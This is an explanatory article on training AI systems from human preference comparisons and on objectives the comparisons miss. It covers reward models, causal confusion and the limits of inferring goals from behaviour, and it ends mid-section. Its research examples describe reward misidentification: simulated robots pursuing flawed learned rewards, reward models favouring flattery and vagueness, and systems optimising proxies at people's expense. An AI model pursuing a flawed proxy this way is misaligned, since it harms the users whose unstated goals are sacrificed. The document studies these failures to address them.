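# Eliciting unstated objectives when training AI systems from preference comparisons

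## How systems are trained from comparisons, and what people leave unsaid

A preference comparison records which of two outputs a person chose, such as the better of two summaries or of two short clips of a simulated robot trying to walk. Developers collect many of these records and use them to train AI systems to produce the kind of output that people choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it shapes much of the behaviour of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is useful because people only have to recognise the better answer, and nobody has to write down a formula for a good one.

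A person's choices between outputs show only part of what they want. They may care a great deal about a property that they never thought to mention and that none of the comparisons tested. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express what they want, and researchers are increasingly looking for procedures that reveal these unstated wants before a system acts without regard to them.

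### Principals, raters and developers

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats an AI system as the agent. In LaCroix's account, the principal may be the user, the designer, the company the system acts for, or even someone the system merely affects.

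AI companies use the word "principal" more narrowly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith reserve the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. That includes Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Third parties in a conversation have interests that count, but they are not principals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar group (OpenAI, developers, and users) and ranks them for cases where their instructions conflict. The narrower sense is the one that matters for elicitation, where a principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system should act.

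A rater compares or scores outputs to produce training data, and is often not the person who uses the system. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model and forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors saw a customer's prompt but not the situation behind it, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong.

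The contractors' choices also partly reflect the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The customer does not always speak for the end user either. A business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. A recorded choice is therefore only indirect evidence of the principal's wishes, even before a model is trained on it, and an objective can be lost each time those wishes pass from one party to another.

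### From comparisons to a trained system

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to the score. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and marked the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and the pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

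Training a language model from comparisons usually starts with a model that already follows instructions fairly well. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to imitate them. Three stages followed.

**Collecting comparisons.** Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models, and a contract of around $500,000 counts as small. Labs also use judgements from AI models, in proportions that outsiders do not know. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early scale had eight points, but its developers, like some others, reduced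 each rating to a winner and a loser before training. Raters choose the better of the two answers shown, even if both are wrong.

**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a model that developers train on preference comparisons to score outputs. It is often a language model with a modified last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The chance that a person chooses A over B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

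P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or, equivalently, that minimise

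loss = −(average over all pairs of log P(chosen over rejected))

The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the choices people made.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can't determine their absolute level. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this particular gap is harmless, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best system in the final stage of training. But a raw score has no meaning by itself, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, by its calibration and by the behaviour that results.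 InstructGPT's reward models did respectably on the first of these tests. In a check that split the contractors into five groups, the models predicted the choices of people whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The contractors disagreed with one another often enough that the models could not have scored much higher.

**Training the system against the reward model.** The system now answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drift, so the quantity to maximise is

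average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the system's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they began, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from. Without it, the system can wander off towards answers that score well for no good reason, or collapse onto a single one.

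Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the test, like the training, relied on the judgement of hired raters, including a separate group who had supplied no training data. If a customer wanted something that these raters could not see in the prompt, both the training and the test would miss it.

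Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the ratio between the probabilities that the trained system and the starting model assign to an answer, so the same loss can adjust the system directly. This implicit reward is also missing whatever the comparisons leave out.

### A flight-booking assistant

Suppose that a user wants an assistant to book flights. The user cares about two things: saving money, with a weight of 1 for every $100 saved, and having a refundable ticket, with a weight of 3. The reward of a ticket, in the user's own eyes, is

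r = 1 × (dollars saved ÷ 100) + 3 × (1 if the ticket is refundable, 0 if not)

The user asks for cheap flights and never mentions refunds. For simplicity, the user is also the rater, so no contractor has to guess what the user wants.

Price and refundability are features, meaning measurable aspects of an output or behaviour. The colour of the airline's logo is also a feature, but the user gives it no weight. An objective is something a principal wants more or less of in an outcome, and this user's two objectives are price and refundability. A constraint is a condition that an outcome must meet whatever else it offers. Refundability would be a constraint if the user rejected every non-refundable ticket, however cheap. With a weight of 3 it is an objective, because a $300 saving exactly makes up for losing it.

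If a user chooses between two tickets with the same refund terms, one of them $100 cheaper, the difference in reward is 1. Since 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73, the user picks the cheaper ticket about 73 times in 100. The other 27 choices are treated as noise from haste, a slip, or a passing whim. The same formula applies to other pairs.

| Ticket A compared with ticket B | r(A) − r(B) | Chance of choosing A |
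|---|---|---|
| $100 cheaper, same refund terms | 1 | 0.73 |
| Same price, A refundable and B not | 3 | 0.95 |
| $200 cheaper, but A not refundable and B refundable | −1 | 0.27 |
| $300 cheaper, but A not refundable and B refundable | 0 | 0.50 |

Fitting reverses the calculation, working from choices back to rewards. If the user took the cheaper ticket in 73 of 100 such pairs, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds, log(73/27), which is about 1. This determines the weight on money, but the data can't determine the weight on refunds if both tickets in every pair have the same refund terms, because the 3 cancels.

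Real reward models have no such list of weights. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that a single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. The two-term reward is a deliberate simplification that lets readers see exactly what is missing.

### Stated and revealed preferences

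A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, such as "a low fare" in reply to the assistant's question about what matters in a flight. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what a person's choices imply they want, given a model of how they choose. The 73 choices out of 100 reveal a weight of about 1 on each $100.

The estimated weight also depends on the assumed model of how the user chooses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. Under that assumption, the same 73 choices imply a weight of about 1.13, because the random answers make the user's preference look somewhat weaker than it is.

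Papers use these terms differently. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as following the "stated preferences" of its contractors and researchers, although the reward model learned from choices between answers, which are closer to revealed preferences in the sense above. The difference matters in practice, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that researchers on recommendation systems have long asked whether a system should respond to what people say or to what their behaviour implies.

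### What counts as an unstated objective

An unstated objective is an objective or constraint that matters to the principal but is absent from the instructions and comparisons that the system receives. The user's wish for a refundable ticket is one if it appears in neither. If the user had never mentioned refunds but had repeatedly chosen refundable tickets over otherwise equal ones, a reward model could learn the objective from those choices, so it would not be unstated in this sense. If the user had asked for a refundable ticket and the assistant had booked another kind, the assistant would simply have failed to follow instructions.

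Anthropic has a similar idea. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should attend to "background desiderata", implicit standards that a response should meet although the user has not stated them and might not mention them even when asked about their final goals. Their example is a programmer who wants help with some code and assumes the answer will stay in the same programming language. OpenAI fills such gaps with defaults, which it describes as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has expressed no preference, and it concedes that the assistant rarely has a view of the user's full situation. A default can supply what most people want, but the assistant cannot use it to distinguish a user who would pay $300 more for a refundable ticket from one who would not pay $10.

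An unstated objective is a goal that a person has but that never reached the training data. This is separate from a different worry in AI safety, that a system might pursue a goal of its own and conceal it from the people who oversee it. An assistant that books the cheapest non-refundable fare may be hiding nothing, and may have learned everything in its training data.

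## Objectives that the comparisons never test

Suppose the flight-booking assistant learns from a travel site that sells only refundable tickets. Even if the user chooses between tickets thousands of times and never clicks the wrong one, their choices won't show how much they value a refund. More comparisons of the same kind or more careful raters won't help, because every ticket on offer was refundable.

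### When every option is refundable

Write w₁ for the weight that a reward model gives to each $100 saved, and w₂ for the weight it gives to a refundable ticket. The difference in reward between two tickets is then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (extra dollars that A saves ÷ 100) + w₂ × (refund(A) − refund(B))

where refund is 1 for a refundable ticket and 0 for any other. If every ticket on the site is refundable, the last bracket is always 0, so the loss is the same for any value of w₂. If training starts with w₂ at 0, nothing in the data ever moves it.

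| Weight on refunds | Chance of choosing A: both refundable, A $100 cheaper | Chance of choosing A: A $200 cheaper but not refundable, B refundable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 (the user's own) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |

All three reward models fit the site's data equally well. With the weight at 0, the model predicts that the user will take the cheaper, non-refundable fare 88 times in 100, but the user would actually take it 27 times. An assistant trained to maximise this reward will seek out non-refundable fares because they tend to be cheap. Testing the model on held-out comparisons would not catch the mistake if those comparisons also came from the site.

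The same blind spot exists in the statistical theory. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study how quickly estimated weights improve as comparisons accumulate. They measure the error of an estimate as the average, over the pairs in the data, of

(estimated difference in reward − true difference in reward)²

By this measure, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. It shrinks faster if only a few features matter. But on the refundable-only site, no pair differs in its refund terms, so a refund weight of 0 adds nothing to this error, and the guarantee, though correct, doesn't cover refunds.

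Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions under which comparisons do suffice. The main one, which they call latent positivity, is that every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the pairs. Those features must also capture everything that affects the reward, and nothing hidden may influence both which pairs people see and how they choose. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two-term flight reward needs only some pairs in which the refund terms differ, as long as the price gap doesn't always change in step with them. For written answers, nobody has a complete list of the features that matter, so nobody can check that the data vary all of them.

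A real reward model can still favour some answers over others on an objective the comparisons never test, because of what its underlying language model learned in earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed early on, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it, and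 reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

More comparisons narrowed the gap, so the data must have contained some information about these values. If the data had contained none, as with the refunds, more comparisons of the same kind would not have narrowed it.

Variety in the data can also shrink during training. Some developers train in rounds, where the current system writes both answers in each new pair and a model picks the winner. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that a single winner-or-loser label mostly records whichever feature dominated the choice. The system then produces more of that feature, so the next round of pairs varies less. In their experiments with two such methods, the mix of features moved further from its starting point with each round,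 as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### When two features move together

Now suppose the site sells both kinds of ticket, but every refundable ticket comes from an airline with a blue logo and every non-refundable one from an airline with a red logo. The user's choices show that refundability and the blue logo are together worth 3, but not how much each contributes. A weight of 3 on refunds and 0 on blue logos fits the data exactly as well as 0 and 3, or 1.5 each, because only the sum affects the predictions.

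Suppose that training assigns the whole 3 to the logo. Later, a blue airline starts selling non-refundable tickets, and the assistant compares one with a refundable ticket from a red airline at the same price. The reward model predicts that the user would choose the blue ticket 95 times in 100, but the user would choose it only about 5 times.

When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, enough data will separate them in principle, but a developer may not have enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, labelled pairs of answers by that reward, and varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training data. They tested the resulting reward models on new pairs, some with the same correlation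 as in training and some with a negative one.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost no problem. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the widely used dataset that the answers came from.

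Sometimes the correlated feature is the kind of prompt that people write. In another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, one simulated group cared about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. When the first group wrote only ordinary requests and the second only provocative ones, the reward models predicted each group's choices on the other group's kind of prompt with less than 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

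*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of such mistakes in learned rewards. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies what a person wants. Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They labeled the comparisons with a known reward function, which ruled out human error, and trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

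| Task | Accuracy of the reward model on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards, not how well the robots had learned to pursue them.

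In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances between spoon and mouth are the same. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance when it should have favoured a smaller absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot carried the food towards the back of the patient's head. No comparison had shown that this was bad. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly with reaching but not with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed.

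These were small networks in simulated worlds. Today's reward models start from large language models with a great deal of general knowledge, so the failure rates don't carry over, but the same kind of mistake does. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined four reward models trained on the popular Skywork collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. People may like lists, or the better answers may have happened to have them.

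Researchers rewrote answers to change one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same, making an answer longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. On average, the added feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The human results come from 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time on lists, which people did like, but more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the average disagreement rate only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

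*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) creates the problem deliberately by putting a flattering phrase in front of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. A reward model can then predict many choices from the phrase alone. The paper proposes training the model to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. This made scores much less sensitive to irrelevant features than strong existing methods did.

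Correcting a reward model's preference for one known feature can create a new problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short (171 words on average) and padded (477 words) versions of the correct answers. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

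Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested such a correction by training a small Llama model against one of the leading reward models and subtracting a penalty for length. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence that the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither. With the penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the correction a success.

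Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. The difference appears in the answers that the system produces after training. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they reviewed reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. Even when developers check the new answers, they can measure only the features they have thought of.

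### Constraints that nobody had to enforce

Suppose the user's employer reimburses only refundable tickets, so the user would reject any other ticket at any price. Refundability is now a constraint. On the site that sells only refundable tickets, this user makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care about refunds. A constraint affects a choice only if at least one option breaks it. Options that break important constraints may be rare in the data because someone has already filtered them out.

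Adding some non-refundable tickets would reveal that the user avoids them, but the Bradley–Terry model has no natural way to represent a refusal to buy them at any price. If the user rejects them every time, the best-fitting probability of rejection is 1, which the logistic function reaches only when the difference in reward is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as w₂ grows. In practice, something like a penalty on large weights or the end of training stops this growth. Theoretical work usually rules out infinite weights from the start. Yao and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed bound on the size of the weights.

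With any finite weight, a large enough saving outweighs the constraint. If w₂ is 10, the model treats refundability as worth $1,000. This works well enough for tickets that differ by at most $300, where the predicted chance of choosing the non-refundable one stays below 1 in 1,000. But if the assistant later books long-haul business class, where a non-refundable ticket might be $1,200 cheaper, the predicted chance rises to 0.88. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how people choose, and whether one formula can describe it, as much as on the data.

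Many constraints are limits, such as a maximum force or a maximum dose. Comparisons in which every option stays well below the limit can't show where it lies. In the scratching task studied by Tien and colleagues, a successful scratch required contact with the itch, some movement between contacts, and a force below a set maximum. The reward model still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and all the necessary measurements. Performance improved sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a proper scratch had occurred. The experiment doesn't isolate the force limit from the other two conditions, so it is better evidence that combined conditions are hard to learn than that limits are.

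### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions a missing objective eventually does as much harm as possible, even if the system pursues the other objectives well. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as savings, comfort and privacy. The system receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes. The result depends on the following assumptions.

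- The person always wants more of every attribute, and so does the proxy for the attributes it includes.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. Lowering one attribute therefore leaves room to raise another.
- For any level of utility u, the feasible states that give the person at least u form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
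- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.
- The proxy never changes, and the system optimises it completely, getting as close as is possible to the highest proxy value that any feasible state offers.

The conclusion is that for any level u, however low, the person's utility eventually falls to u or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the system optimises it. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Without it, a system could fully optimise some proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

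The proof starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy value among those that give the person at least u. This state exists because the set of such states is compact. Taking a little away from an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on an included one raises the proxy value, since the proxy does not include the omitted attribute. So some feasible state has a higher proxy value than every state that gives the person at least u. A system that optimises the proxy completely must eventually pass the starting state's proxy value, and from then on the person's utility is below u.

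Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose owner cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility is 16. Optimizing the proxy shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, which at first raises utility, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and then lowers it. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

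In that version the loss is also modest, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Similarly, the user loses at most 3 per ticket when the flight assistant ignores refunds, and is better off if the non-refundable fare saves more than $300. The theorem's arbitrarily large losses require an omitted attribute that can fall very low, such as someone's health or the security of their bank account.

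For systems trained from comparisons, the proof's weakest assumption is that a fixed proxy is optimised completely. Developers penalise drift from the starting model, stop training after a while, and collect new comparisons when they notice something wrong. In the recommendation example, stopping early can leave the person better off than before. The assumption of scarcity is also open to doubt, because a polite answer need not be any less accurate. These objections weaken the prediction of disaster, but they don't remove the trade-off at the centre of the proof. Where an omitted attribute does compete with a rewarded one, more optimisation will tend to reduce the omitted one.

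A proxy reward can lead to a bad result even when it includes the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate step toward that goal. Reaching the goal sends the system into a long stretch with little reward, so it gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step permanently.

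Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes would help. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the included attributes as the person does. This is hard to arrange because the system would have to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. Each step then brings an improvement, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions, and that the attributes don't all matter equally. The person has to notice when an omitted attribute has started to matter, and be able to say so.

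## What a choice is taken to mean

Suppose the travel site fills every gap in its data by selling tickets with every combination of price, refund terms and logo, and the user chooses among them thousands of times. The developer now has a complete record of what the user chooses, but to infer the user's goal from it, the developer still has to assume something about how goals lead to choices. The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption, and a different one implies a different goal from the same record.

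### The same choices, opposite goals

A user choosing between two tickets at the same price, only one of them refundable, picks the refundable one 95 times in 100. So far we have taken this to mean that a refund is worth 3 to the user, but other explanations fit equally well.

| What a refund is worth to the user | How the user chooses | Chance of choosing the refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usually picks the ticket they want more | 0.95 |
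| −3 | Usually picks the ticket they want less | 0.95 |
| 0 | Clicks on refundable tickets out of habit | 0.95 |

In the second row, the user dislikes refundable tickets and keeps buying them by mistake, perhaps because they misread the site's labels. To see why no further comparison can rule this out, write β for the direction and strength of the link between reward and choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

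The usual model sets β to 1. Setting β to −1 and reversing the sign of every weight leaves the product of β and the weights unchanged, so both versions predict the same choices for every pair of tickets. But an assistant that used the weights to decide what to buy would rank the tickets in opposite orders under the two versions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which holds the goals, and a planner, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward could produce the same behaviour.

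The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the behaviour. Any full explanation therefore contains the behaviour, and can't be much simpler than the behaviour is.
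2. A few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd explanation of it. One is that the person has no goals and just acts this way. Another is that their only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. A third is that they want the reverse and always take the worst action. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Whatever the right explanation is, putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner gives another that fits just as well. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

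Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is very short. But the minus-sign argument holds in any language that can express a minus sign briefly.

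They also give a more natural example than the user who always buys the wrong ticket. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but sensible reasoning could lead from either one to the call.

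One could watch Alice in a hand where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about how people behave. One could also examine how her mind works. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she calculates odds or studies Bob's manner, provided the variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody has such names for the parts of a human brain.

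Armstrong and Mindermann accept the reply that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning goals from behaviour, as long as somebody supplies the assumptions.

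The assumption that people mostly buy what they want is fairly safe for plane tickets, and it rules out the second row of the table. It is less safe when people make the same mistake repeatedly. The Bradley–Terry model treats a user who always overlooks the baggage fee in the small print as one who doesn't mind paying it, and more data only strengthens that inference. Asking the user helps, but it also requires an assumption, because answering a question is behaviour too, and what people say doesn't always match what they choose.

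In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers a plan for AI systems that observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then help, perhaps asking clarifying questions. The "easy" version of the problem grants the system unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour. Christiano argues that even then, it is hard to find a better policy than the human one the system learns from. If a user overlooks baggage fees when buying flights, an assistant that copies the user's purchases will repeat the error. To do better, it has to identify those purchases as mistakes.

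### Judging what happened or judging the decision

Even a rater who makes no mistakes can mean different things by a choice. Someone who compares two clips of a robot might be judging what happened in each clip, or how well the robot acted. Most research assumes the first. It supposes that raters respond to partial return, the total reward collected during a clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

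where logistic is the function from the Bradley–Terry model.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation onward. A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of 0. The chance of choosing a clip rises as its regret falls:

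P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

The two models can rank the same clips in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car driving fast towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts with a car about to crash and shows it escaping with a scrape. Suppose a scrape scores −1, a crash scores −5, and nothing else affects the score.

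| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start, V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end, V(end) | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return would choose the car heading for the wall 73 times in 100, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. A rater who judges by regret would choose it less than once in 100. Most people would surely judge by regret here.

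When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of the action taken with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. People can judge a decision by its expected result or its actual one, and the instructions may influence which they use.

The choice of model also affects what we can learn from comparisons. Adding a constant to every score is harmless for written answers, but it can change which behaviour is best in a task whose length varies. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the partial-return model still predicts the same choices. But the robot now earns a point per step, and does best by never reaching the goal. The same change would alter the regrets, because it alters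 which actions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, and every possible pair of clips appears infinitely often, then fitting the regret model recovers a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. The proof depends on raters recognising the best behaviour when they see it, which is hard in a task they don't know well.

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught 50 participants a game about a delivery van on a grid, with the rewards described as dollar amounts, and collected 1,812 choices between short clips. The regret model fit these choices better than the partial return model, but neither fit them well. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice that people made.

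With enough of this data, both models led to near-perfect driving, and the regret model did so more often when there was less data. The partial-return model also needed extra pairs that the researchers had picked to help it. Without them, it produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems trained on the partial-return assumption have worked. If people choose by regret and a developer fits partial return, the learned score for each action is roughly the negative of its regret, so it is about 0 for the best action and lower for the others. A system that maximises an exact version of this score behaves just as it would under the true reward, so the developer may never notice that the assumption was wrong.

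But the developer has learned only which moves were good, not why. The score for steering towards the wall is low because of a crash that the clip never showed. If somebody removes the wall, the score is out of date, but the objective of avoiding crashes still holds. And if a small error puts the score for the best action somewhere slightly above 0, a system may go round in circles to keep collecting it.

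These differences mostly disappear when raters compare single answers from a chatbot, because a complete answer has no later steps to consider. They will matter more as developers collect comparisons of long tasks, where an agent can be in a promising or hopeless position when the excerpt ends.

### Changing how people answer

A developer whose model of raters is wrong can improve the model or try to make the raters fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in three experiments with the delivery game. All participants first learned the game and its rewards. Some then received help or instructions that pushed them to judge by partial return, others were pushed to judge by regret, and a control group received no such help or instructions.

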